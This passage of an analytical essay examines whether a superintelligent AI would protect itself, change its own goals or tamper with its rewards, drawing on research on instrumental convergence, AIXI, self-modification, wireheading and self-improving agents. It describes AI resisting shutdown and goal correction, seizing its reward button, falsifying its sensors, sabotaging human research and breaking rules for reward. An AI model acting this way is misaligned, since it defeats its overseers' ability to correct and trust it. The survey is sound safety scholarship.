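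Embryo selection could hardly do this at its present strength. If everyone born in a given year gained six IQ points, the number with an IQ above 145 would be about three and a half times as large. If only 1 per cent of parents used the method, that number would rise by about 2.5 per cent. A child from an embryo chosen in 2027 would not start research until about 2050. Editing the genes of adults would be quicker, but nobody has shown that it can raise intelligence, and the adult brain has finished most of its growth.

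Another objection is that cleverer people would build AI faster. Suppose that at the present pace researchers need 10 years to build a superhuman AI and 30 years to learn how to control one. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, they will need 5 years and 15 years, and will still build the AI before they can control it. Enhancement helps only if it speeds up work on control much more than work on capability, or if something else holds capability back.

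Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that raising human intelligence might well help people control AI more than it helps them build it. Building more capable machines can proceed largely by trial and error, whereas controlling the first superhuman one requires foresight, which intelligence is supposed to improve. This is plausible, but the Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Its physicists were about as gifted as any group ever to work on one problem, and they used their foresight to build the bomb as well as to check that it would not ignite the atmosphere. Higher intelligence also would not remove the incentive to cut corners in the racing model.

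Yudkowsky and Soares avoid much of this objection by asking for the halt first. Enhanced people could then work on control while the law kept everyone from building the machine, though some of the enhanced people might be unusually good at evading it. But researchers of ordinary ability would have the same decades to work in. To show that enhancement is also needed, Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue that these researchers could not solve the problem however long they had.

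## Whether an ideal agent protects its own existence

Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt because they expect a superhuman machine to outlast the people who build it. Their expectation rests on the best general argument that intelligence is not self-destructive, which is that an agent can usually achieve more of whatever it wants by continuing to exist. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom made a similar claim about goals that help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. These include survival, keeping the same final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

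### Why almost any goal favours survival

The argument assumes that the agent has a goal for the future and chooses actions by how far they advance that goal. It also assumes that the agent expects to advance the goal more by continuing to work than by stopping, and that it knows it can be destroyed and by what. Finally, it assumes that protecting itself helps the goal more than it hinders it. An agent that meets all these conditions has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

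Suppose a machine's only goal is that somebody proves a certain theorem. It estimates a 90 per cent chance of a proof if it keeps running and 20 per cent if its makers switch it off. If there is a 30 per cent chance that they will switch it off, the overall chance of a proof is 69 per cent (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2). Disabling the switch would raise it to 90 per cent.

The reasons to expect the machine to preserve itself are also reasons for its makers to worry. They are the people most likely to switch it off, and they use energy, land and materials that it could use. Omohundro's example is a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, would resist being turned off and take resources regardless of anyone's safety. It would do this without any hostility to people, because its goal doesn't take them into account.

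Survival is still only a means to finding the proof. If a better machine with a 95 per cent chance of finding it were ready to take over, the first machine would do best to let its makers replace it.

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave part of the argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple case, a machine can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we pick the value of each outcome at random in the same way, shutting down is best only a quarter of the time.

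In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's list by considering agents with random desires. He found that rational choice favours options that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or leave more choices for later, but found no bias towards the other items on the list, including survival and resources. This fits the simple case, where staying on does well because it offers three outcomes to choose from. If a machine that stayed on could only sit in a locked room, staying on and shutting down would each be best half the time. Gallow concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to the prediction that superintelligence will lead to catastrophe.

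I think his result matters less for actual AI than for the claim that rationality alone is enough.

Developers train real systems to finish long tasks. A system that does this well has to keep working and obtain what it needs, so it may meet the premises more often than an agent whose goals were picked at random. But developers can also try to build systems that don't meet the premises. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building systems that explain and predict things without pursuing goals in the world.

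### AIXI

An agent whose intelligence is not in doubt makes it easier to judge whether survival follows from intelligence itself. Marcus Hutter defined such an agent, AIXI, in 2000. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) explains that AIXI treats the world as an unknown computer program that returns an observation and a reward after each action, as in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence.

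AIXI starts with every possible program and gives each one a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so a program 10 bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. AIXI discards every program that contradicts what it has observed. It then averages each plan's total future reward over the remaining programs, using these weights, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest average.

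No agent is more intelligent than AIXI on Legg and Hutter's measure. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, and there is no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an answer. Researchers have built rough approximations, one of which learned to play Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules.

Hutter left open whether AIXI could learn to protect itself or would need some self-preservation built in. He thought that a robot with AIXI for a brain would need a teacher at first, or it would run out of battery. He also thought it would probably kill itself if its upbringing led it to expect maximal reward forever after death, and probably would not if it expected minimal reward.

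### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) made the question precise in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers run for ever without producing another observation, and no algorithm can find and remove them all. Suppose AIXI assigns a 60 per cent chance to seeing a red light next, 30 per cent to seeing a green one, and the other 10 per cent to no observation. Martin and colleagues interpret that 10 per cent as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, where death means that the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions.

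The missing 10 per cent adds nothing to the reward AIXI expects. If red brings a reward of 1 and green brings 0.5, the expected reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.75, the same as if the remaining 10 per cent led to a reward of 0. Martin and colleagues prove that, in general, dying is equivalent for a reward-maximising agent to entering a state that it can never leave and in which every reward is 0. AIXI therefore acts as if death had a reward of 0, although nobody chose that value.

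Whether 0 is a bad result depends on the other rewards. Consider an agent that can live in two ways or die, and subtract 1 from every reward it receives:

| Option | Reward per step | After subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant life | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Dull life | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Death | 0 | 0 |

The pleasant life still scores 0.2 higher than the dull one, so the agent's ranking of ways to live is unchanged. But death has moved from last place to first, because a dead agent receives no rewards to subtract from. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that already knows how its world works will avoid certain death if rewards are never negative and some action is expected to bring a positive total. They also prove that such an agent will die at the first opportunity if all rewards are negative.

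An engineer could easily make this change by accident. In standard reinforcement learning, where probabilities add up to 1, subtracting the same amount from every reward does not affect which plan is best.

Even an agent with positive rewards will risk its life for a large enough reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a choice between a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a dangerous one that gives 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. Each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1 in total, and always choosing the dangerous one is worth two thirds. The dangerous action would be worth taking if its reward were more than 3. A more patient agent would need a larger reward to take the same risk. If each step's reward counted 95 per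 cent as much as the one before, the dangerous action would have to give more than 21.

The designer can fix this by including death in the model as an explicit state with its own reward. Subtracting 1 from every reward then lowers death's from 0 to −1, and the agent goes on living. But the designer has to choose death's reward. With the original rewards, setting it at 0.6 would make death better than the dull life and worse than the pleasant one. AIXI's unlimited ability to learn and plan doesn't determine what that reward should be.

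Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might even want an agent that prefers death. Such an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself into a superintelligence. Other proposals for automatic shutdown rely on an explicit rule that a clever agent might evade, but this agent would have no reason to evade shutdown. The researchers admit that it would also be dangerous and would need a safe way to end itself. Otherwise, it might burn down the building or provoke people into attacking it.

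The missing probability may also have nothing to do with death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of dying. They think it is just as natural to treat it as ignorance, in which case the missing 10 per cent could belong to the red light, the green light or anything else. One established method for choosing under that kind of ignorance gives the same values as AIXI's usual formula. The effect of changing the rewards follows from the arithmetic under either reading, but calling that effect an attitude to death is an interpretation.

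### How survival hides danger

If the missing probability represents death, AIXI will come to underestimate its danger. Suppose it starts equally confident in two worlds that look identical, except that one has a 10 per cent chance of killing it at every step. Each step it survives multiplies the odds on the dangerous world by 0.9. After 50 steps the odds are about 1 to 194, and AIXI puts its chance of dying at the next step at about 0.05 per cent, even if it is in the dangerous world and the true chance is still 10 per cent.

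Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated chance of death tends to 0 along the path it actually follows, however dangerous its environment is. Its reasoning is correct, because survival is more likely in a safe world. Of a thousand agents in the dangerous world, only about five would last 50 steps. But the only event that would be evidence for the dangerous world is the agent's own death, after which it can learn nothing.

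The same problem came up with the human record, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked against the lifespans of other species. An agent could make a similar check by watching what happens to agents like itself, but only if it recognised that it was like them.

AIXI can still believe that some actions would kill it. Suppose it can walk along a path or jump off a cliff. If it always walks, it never gathers evidence about jumping, and it may go on believing that the fall would be fatal. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't. Its belief about the fall must therefore come from its initial weights or from earlier experience of something similar.

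### The anvil problem

AIXI can represent the possibility that its observations will stop, but not that they depend on a particular computer. Fox's *Anvil Problem* traces the best-known statement of this difficulty to a 2008 comment by Yudkowsky, who wrote that AIXI would at some point "drop an anvil on [its] own head" to see what happened, because it could not conceive of an outside event changing its computations.

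In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the underlying assumption with Alexei, a man playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller and learns about it only from the screen. He can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can damage his brain. AIXI's relation to its world is like Alexei's to the game. They contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material and can alter herself. They call agents like her embedded, and every real person or machine is one.

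Emmy can work out that a falling anvil would stop her from thinking. AIXI might predict in detail how an anvil would flatten the computer it runs on, but its formula assumes that it will still be choosing the best action afterwards. For the same reason, it might sell that computer for scrap if the metal were worth something.

*The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, considers several simple remedies. Engineers could give AIXI a sensor that reads its own transistors. AIXI would learn to predict the readings without inferring that its memory depends on the transistors. Engineers could also punish AIXI as it approached a cliff, but it might still suspect a large reward lay at the bottom. It might also notice that the punishments came from human hands pressing a button, and conclude that it would be better off if those hands were gone.

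Another remedy is to define a special observation that means death. But AIXI has never received this observation, and a program that produces everything AIXI has seen so far and then more of the same is shorter than one that switches to the new symbol. AIXI therefore gives the shorter program more weight.

One commenter on the dialogue points out that AIXI already considers programs that stop producing observations, and that one of these could sometimes be the most plausible. Another reports Hutter's view that the problem will not matter in practice, because an agent with a camera can watch its own body and build a model of it. A parent remarks that small children would also kill themselves by this sort of mistake if nobody watched them. People learn to avoid injury partly through pain and supervision, long before they know what a brain does.

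Fox also mentions an argument that changing how AIXI treats actions it did not choose might solve the problem in practice. Suppose engineers harmlessly interfere with the computer so that the robot's arm moves left when AIXI has chosen right. The original AIXI would treat the movement as its own choice. A modified version could recalculate what it had chosen, notice the mismatch and learn that tampering with the computer disrupts its actions. It could then infer that an anvil would disrupt them permanently, without believing that it was the computer. This seems promising, but it relies on engineers to provide the right experience before AIXI gets near an anvil.

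### Putting the agent inside its world

The anvil is one symptom of a more general problem, which is that AIXI cannot model itself. It considers only worlds that a program of a certain kind can generate, and no such program can perform AIXI's own calculations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the world contains a second AIXI, the true world is missing from the first one's list of possibilities. Any guarantee that depends on the true world being on that list no longer applies.

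Researchers have solved part of this problem. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the device. It avoids contradictions by answering at random where any definite answer would prove false. If AIXI and the worlds it considers can all use such an oracle, those worlds can contain agents as powerful as AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, think highly of this approach, partly because a program can approximate one of these oracles ever more closely. The approach is seriously limited because the agent still has unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how the agent would treat an opportunity to become more intelligent.

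Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues introduce Self-AIXI in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. This agent is uncertain about its own behaviour as well as the world, and learns to predict both. Wyeth and Hutter also study a more direct change, in which AIXI predicts its actions and observations as a single sequence. They prove that this version can fail to learn a world that repeats each action back as the next observation, if somebody chooses the actions to mislead it. Rescaling its probabilities at each step to add up to 1 lets it learn such worlds, but on Martin and colleagues' interpretation, rescaling also removes the chance of death from the forecast.

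Other proposals depart further from AIXI. In a 2012 model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, the agent is a set of bits inside the program that runs the world, so anything that changes those bits changes the agent. The model fully captures the anvil problem, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) discusses Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory, which builds on methods for agents that cannot assume their hypotheses include the true world.

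Self-knowledge also creates new ways to go wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own program and can take either $5 or $10. It looks for a proof that taking $5 would earn more, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. If the agent proved the statement "taking $5 earns $5, and taking $10 earns nothing", it would take the $5. The claim about the $10 would then be true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, since logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition never holds.

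A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true. If a system can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself, by a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. So with enough time the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. An agent that used this method to choose between staying on and shutting down could shut down for an equally bad reason.

### From ideal agents to real ones

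Nobody will ever build AIXI, and Martin and colleagues warn that agents people can build may behave differently. The effect of the rewards, at least, does not depend on unlimited computation. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe an agent crossing a small grid that has one exit worth 1 and another worth −1. An ordinary computer can quickly work out that if the reward for each step is below about −1.6, the best plan is to head for the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one.

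These examples come close to the test needed for the conditional claim, because the agent's ability stays fixed while its goal changes. The agent protects its life under one set of rewards and ends it under another. A maximally intelligent agent therefore need not endanger itself, which is strong evidence against the structural claim as it applies to the agent's own survival. The examples are equally strong evidence against the claim that enough intelligence guarantees self-preservation.

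The anvil problem shows that a suitable goal is not enough either, because the agent must also understand that its future choices depend on the machine that makes them. Today's language models have learned from a great deal of writing about computers, including what happens when someone unplugs one, so they are much less likely than AIXI to miss this. Researchers have to observe how AI agents behave when people try to limit them, which these theorems cannot predict.

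An agent that knows which computer it runs on can protect that computer from accidents, but also from people who want to switch it off. By contrast, one reply to *The Problem with AIXI* observes that an AIXI foolish enough to destroy itself only wastes its makers' money. But a lack of self-knowledge would not make an agent safe. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that even an agent that doesn't know it has a body could learn that people control its rewards, and could then try to take the reward button from them.

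## Agents that change themselves

A machine that can reach its own reward button may also be able to change its own code. It could then make itself faster, give itself a different goal or write a program to replace it. Self-modification is a direct way for intelligence to defeat itself, because an agent with a new goal may do nothing its earlier self cared about. The agent could also undo whatever its makers did to keep it safe.

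Omohundro thought that capable agents would protect both their existence and their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if a future self still pursues it. Similarly, a parent would refuse a pill that made her content to let her children starve, even though she would feel happy after taking it. Whether a machine would refuse a similar change to its goals depends on how it calculates the value of the future.

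### Which goal does the judging

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalize Omohundro's argument. At each step, their agent acts in the world and chooses the goal or decision rule it will use at the next step. A proof that this agent is safe would also cover real machines, which have less freedom to change themselves.

A goal in this model is a function that scores each step between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores, multiplying by γ for each step of delay, so the most it can collect is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if γ is 0.99. One example is a chess-playing agent that sends its moves as text. It discovers a bug that lets it send a command instead, which changes its goal so that every situation scores 1. Suppose it expects to average 0.6 per step if it keeps trying to win and 0.1 once it stops caring. Three kinds of agent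 would value the command differently:

| Agent | Goal it scores the future by | Whose moves it predicts | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its changed self's | 60 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present self's | 60 | 60 |
| Hedonistic | Whatever goal it will have by then | Either | 60 | 100 |

Only the hedonistic agent has a reason to send the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent, because it predicts its moves as though nothing could change how it chooses them. It might send the command, or wreck its own circuits, without expecting either to affect its later choices. AIXI makes much the same mistake about the anvil.

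Everitt and colleagues prove that the realistic agent never damages its goal. Suppose it were about to adopt a decision rule that would choose badly after some particular observation. The agent gives every observation at least a small chance of occurring, so this flaw lowers the score it expects, judged by its present goal. Keeping the present rule would score higher, so adopting the flawed one can't be the best action. The same reasoning covers every later change of rule. An earlier proof by Bill Hibbard showed only that at least one of the agent's best plans leaves it unchanged. The newer theorem is more useful for safety because it shows that all of the best plans are harmless, though the agent may still rewrite its code to run faster.

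But a realistic agent protects its goal whether or not the goal is good. If its makers specified the goal wrongly, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they designed the agent to learn its goal gradually from people, it has a reason to stop learning and keep its current goal. Goal preservation can therefore keep an agent from ruining itself while putting its makers in more danger.

### Machines that stop working

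Menezes argued the opposite in the same year: a designed superintelligence would simplify its goal and become inert. His example is a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles in a three-by-three grid. A program earns 100 for putting the tiles in order and loses 1 for each move, so a two-move solution scores 98. If the program can also rewrite the scoring rule to return infinity, doing so scores higher than any solution, so it rewrites the rule and leaves the tiles where they are. Menezes thinks no safeguard could prevent this, because a superintelligence would find a way around anything a human could devise.

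The disagreement is about which rule to use when scoring the act of rewriting the rule. Menezes uses the new rule, as a hedonistic agent would. By the original rule, rewriting it achieves nothing, because the tiles are still out of order. A realistic agent would therefore leave the rule alone and, however clever it was, have no reason to look for a way round the safeguard.

Neither argument settles which kind of agent people will build. Everitt and colleagues think that designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build an ignorant or hedonistic agent. A hedonistic agent might not sit idle. The puzzle program gets an infinite score at once, so it has nothing more to gain, but an agent that scores 1 per step only while it runs has a reason to fight anyone who might switch it off or restore its old goal. Everitt and colleagues compare such agents to computer viruses and leave open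 when a hedonistic agent would fight rather than sit idle.

Menezes adds that safeguards could make matters worse, because the longer a superintelligence is unable to change its goal, the more time it has to start an evolutionary process, whose products would try to persist.

### Agents that deceive their own senses

An agent can also keep its goal but falsify the evidence of achieving it. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through implanted wires. Some rats kept pressing the lever instead of eating, and starved. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a companion to the work on self-modification, distinguishes the reward an agent has earned from the reward it observes. If the agent rewires its sensor to always report 1, it observes a reward of 1 regardless of what it has earned.

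Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined giving agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box" that lets them set their own inputs. They compared agents that seek reward, a particular goal, correct predictions or new knowledge. According to *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), they argue that the first three would use the box, though their arguments are not complete proofs. The reward-seeker can get a reward of 1 at every step by using the box and averages less without it. The goal-seeker can show itself the observation that means success, and the predictor can feed itself something perfectly predictable. The knowledge-seeker would not consistently choose the box, because it learns little from inputs it made up.

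The reward-seeker stays active while it uses the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that, under reasonable conditions, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its own code intact. People who could disconnect the box would then be a threat to it.

The theorem about realistic agents does not rule this out. A chess-playing agent whose goal is to receive high rewards could keep that goal perfectly and still tamper with the chess program so that it falsely reports wins. One proposed remedy is to define the goal in terms of the agent's model of the world instead of its inputs. A false report would then not count as a win, as long as the model is accurate enough for the agent to tell the difference.

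Simple programs already exploit this kind of gap. Researchers trained game-playing programs by penalising them for losing, and some found complicated sequences of moves that crashed the game just before they would have lost.

### Why errors of choice compound

The realistic agent in the theorem always picks the best action, which no real agent can do. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied what happens when the agent falls slightly short in one of four ways:

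- An ε-optimiser chooses imperfectly. The expected value of its action is at most ε below the best available.
- An ε-misaligned agent chooses perfectly for a slightly wrong goal, which scores any situation at most ε too high or too low.
- An ε-ignorant agent has slightly wrong beliefs. The probability it gives to any event at the next step is off by at most ε.
- An impatient agent uses too small a γ. With γ = 0.9 it would take a reward of 1 now over a reward of 2 in ten steps' time, whereas with γ = 0.99 it would wait.

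Only the harm from imperfect choice grows as the agent changes itself. Suppose the agent discounts each later step by a factor of γ = 0.99, so that it can collect at most 100, and its first decision is within ε = 0.01 of the best. It could hand over control to a program that works perfectly for 917 steps and then does nothing forever. At the start, everything from step 918 onwards is worth at most 0.99^917 × 100, or just under 0.01, so the agent might make this mistake. When step 918 arrives, it loses the whole 100 it could still have collected.

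The general bound follows in the same way. A loss of δ at step *t* is worth γ^(*t*−1) × δ at the first step, and the agent's error there is at most ε. So δ can't be more than ε/γ^(*t*−1), and it can't be more than the total value available either. The most the agent can lose is therefore

min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ))

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this limit is about 0.03 at step 101, 1.5 at step 501 and 11 at step 701, and it reaches 100, the most the agent can collect, at about step 918. With γ = 0.9, the agent can collect at most 10, and the limit reaches that at about step 67. An ε-optimiser that couldn't change itself would make a fresh choice at step 918, again within 0.01 of the best, but the self-modifying agent can no longer do this because its earlier changes have already determined how it acts.

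The other three agents choose perfectly by their own standards. Each rejects any successor that would do worse by its slightly wrong goal, beliefs or discount factor, so its errors are no larger at step 918 than at step 1, though they can still be very large. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2 out of 100 for the misaligned agent and at most 99.5 for the ignorant one. Tětek and colleagues show that the worst-case loss from wrong beliefs is at least half of that upper limit, so an agent whose probabilities are off by one percentage point could lose about half of everything attainable without ever changing itself.

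These figures describe the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would do so badly. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody outside ever corrects it. If engineers instead restored the original program every 100 steps, and it was again within 0.01 of the best from that point, the limit would never rise above 0.03. Because correction would help so much, it is more serious that a realistic agent would resist it.

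The losses also fall in a future that the agent hardly values, so by its own standards it has barely made a mistake. But they still matter to designers who care about the distant future and use a low γ only to keep the calculation manageable. Tětek and colleagues ask whether an agent that knew it was prone to error would be more reluctant to change itself. In their model, this knowledge might not help, because the agent can make the same error when reasoning about its own errors.

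### Trusting a successor

All these agents can predict what each possible successor would do. An agent that builds something more intelligent than itself can't predict this in detail. If it could work out every choice in advance, it would hardly need the successor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked how such an agent could still trust its successor. Agents "tile" if they build successors that share their essential properties and build similar successors in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

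Suppose an agent acts only after proving that an action is safe, and is considering a successor with the same rule and the same logical axioms. The agent can prove that the successor will act only on a proof of safety. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, the agent also needs the principle that whatever these axioms prove safe really is safe.

Löb's theorem, which also explains the error of the agent choosing between $5 and $10, blocks that last step, because axioms that proved this principle for every statement would also prove every statement, including false ones. A consistent agent can have the trust it needs only for actions it can already prove safe, and it doesn't know which actions its successor will take. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle.

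The agent could trust a successor with weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor would need an even weaker successor of its own. An agent that started with 100 levels of trust would run out after 100 generations, each able to prove less than the one before.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described some technical ways to avoid this decline, all with drawbacks. Later work mostly replaced proof with probability. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that learns to trust its own later probabilities. This is trust in the same method after more computation, not in a new design. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities,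 and they sketch conditions under which such agents do tile. Their agents use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before making any observations.

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a set of working notes that builds on their results, concludes that an error in predicting a later choice carries through to the outcome without growing. So if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, it doesn't permanently prevent trust.

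An agent that relies on probability instead of proof accepts a risk that proof would have excluded. If each new version has a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping the original goal, the chance that the goal survives 1,000 versions is about 37 per cent (0.999^1000). Still, the Löbian obstacle limits certainty and doesn't predict how real systems will behave. It applies directly to designs such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Nobody builds language models that way, and people routinely hand work to cleverer colleagues without proving anything about them.

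### An AI with its own alignment problem

An agent could avoid these dangers by not building a successor. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would choose not to. If people should fear a more capable AI because its goals may differ from theirs, an AI should fear a more capable successor for the same reason.

He imagines AI1, an AI that makes paperclips, and AI2, its more capable successor. If AI2's goal is to collect steel, it might take apart the hardware AI1 runs on. Copying AI1's goal into AI2 would not solve the problem if that goal covers only the clips an agent makes itself, because AI2 would then be a stronger competitor for the same wire.

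AI1 could instead train AI2 with the same reward signal it receives. But a system may learn a goal that merely coincided with reward during training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, a program learned to collect keys and open chests in a world where chests outnumbered keys. When researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it needed only half of them. Similarly, AI1 might have learned to value bending metal, while AI2 might learn from the same reward to value casting it. AI2 would make more paperclips, but AI1 would regard this as a disaster because AI2 would not value bending. AI1 also could not copy its real goal into AI2, because that goal is spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read.

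Whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it becomes able to do so, to see the danger, and to align a successor. Salib thinks it will see the danger first and be able to align a successor last, since most people can follow the argument for AI risk, a few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". Several AIs might enforce the pause by showing one another their code, and they might sabotage human research to prevent a dangerous rival.

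The prediction is hard to test while people decide which systems to train. A company can improve a model without the old version's agreement, and Salib acknowledges that people could build superhuman AI this way. His argument also requires an AI that cares what happens after it is gone. A system that only wants to finish its current task, and doesn't care about its own survival or its successor's goals, has no reason to refuse to help build that successor. The usual case for AI danger relies on the same premises, so anyone who doubts that real systems will have lasting goals should doubt both arguments.

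AI1 and AI2 might also be less at odds than Salib supposes. He expects an AI's goals to refer to itself, because training rewards a system for what that system does. But a program trained to give correct answers may have a goal that doesn't depend on which copy gives them. If an AI's goal is for paperclips to exist, no matter who makes them, an exact copy would work toward the same goal. Salib replies that large groups can behave in ways that none of their members intended, as companies and governments do. An AI could reduce that risk by giving each copy one short task and deleting the copy afterward.

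Faster hardware seems safer still, since it leaves the program unchanged. Salib answers that building a chip factory would attract attention and that a mind running at very high speed might develop different priorities. The first point doesn't apply to an AI that rents more computers, and the second is speculative. An AI might become much more capable through such improvements before it had to risk changing its goals.

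Competition weakens the case further. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its developer will soon replace it with a system that doesn't share its goals. If it leaves itself unchanged, those goals have a 10 per cent chance of surviving. It would do better to create a successor that could avoid replacement and had a 30 per cent chance of keeping the goals, even though they would probably still be lost. And if only reckless AIs improve themselves, they will become the most capable.

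*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues, against Salib, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, but that people may not like the changes they make. Even if Salib is right, the pause would protect people only until an AI solved its own alignment problem. It could then make successors that share its goals, which need not be ours.

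### Systems that learn from their own output

Salib's pause depends on an AI understanding what improving itself would involve, but existing methods of self-improvement don't require that understanding. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a repeated, automatic process in which a model's earlier outputs feed its later training without continuous human supervision. The model gathers or writes training data, selects the best of it, trains on the selection and refines its answers, while an automatic evaluator tracks the results. Parts of this process clearly work. Yang and colleagues describe a project that chose web pages for training by how educational a language model judged them to be, which improved results on two standard tests by 12 and 24 per cent over unfiltered data.

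Training on generated text can also degrade a model. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model (125 million parameters) on Wikipedia articles. They had it write new text, trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

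Rare material disappears first. Suppose one word in a thousand is "buttress", and each generation of a model learns from 1,000 words that the previous one wrote. The chance that the word is missing from a sample is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. If it is missing, no later generation will learn it. Each generation learns its training text reasonably well, but that text is a slightly poorer sample every time.

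Developers can largely prevent this by keeping some real text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10 per cent of the original data in each round, the model got only slightly worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained why in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), using a simple statistical model. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the new data joins the old, generation *i* supplies a fraction 1/*i* of the total and adds 1/*i*² as much error as the first. Since the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, the total error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first generation, however long the process continues. Experiments with models of text, images and molecules showed the same contrast.

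An AI agent can change its behaviour without retraining by keeping notes on past tasks and consulting them later. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a coding agent before and after it accumulated such notes. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share it carried out rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, though the underlying model had not changed. In another example, a customer-service agent found in its records that refunds had earned high ratings, and began to offer them to customers who had only asked a question.

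The agent became less safe without deciding to. Like the ignorant agent, it acted without considering how its actions would affect its later behaviour. Telling it to treat its memories as references rather than rules restored only some of the refusals. But refusing harmful requests is a narrow measure of safety. The fault also lay in the agent's notes, so its makers could presumably undo the damage by deleting them.

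Retraining can have a similar effect. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes experiments with two open models of about 8 billion parameters, in tasks where breaking a rule brought a higher reward. The models' earlier safety training wore off quickly as they learned from their own results, and in groups of agents, successful violations spread from one agent to another. The experimenters set these rewards themselves, so the results show the effect of such incentives but not how common they are.

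*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026), named after a social network for AI agents, argues more generally that a society of agents can't keep learning, stay completely cut off from people and remain as safe as it began, all at once. Agents that learn only from one another gradually lose safe responses to rare situations, much as Shumailov's models lost rare words. The argument depends on complete isolation, which developers can avoid by regularly adding new human judgements to what the agents learn from.

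## AI agents that acted outside their limits in 2026

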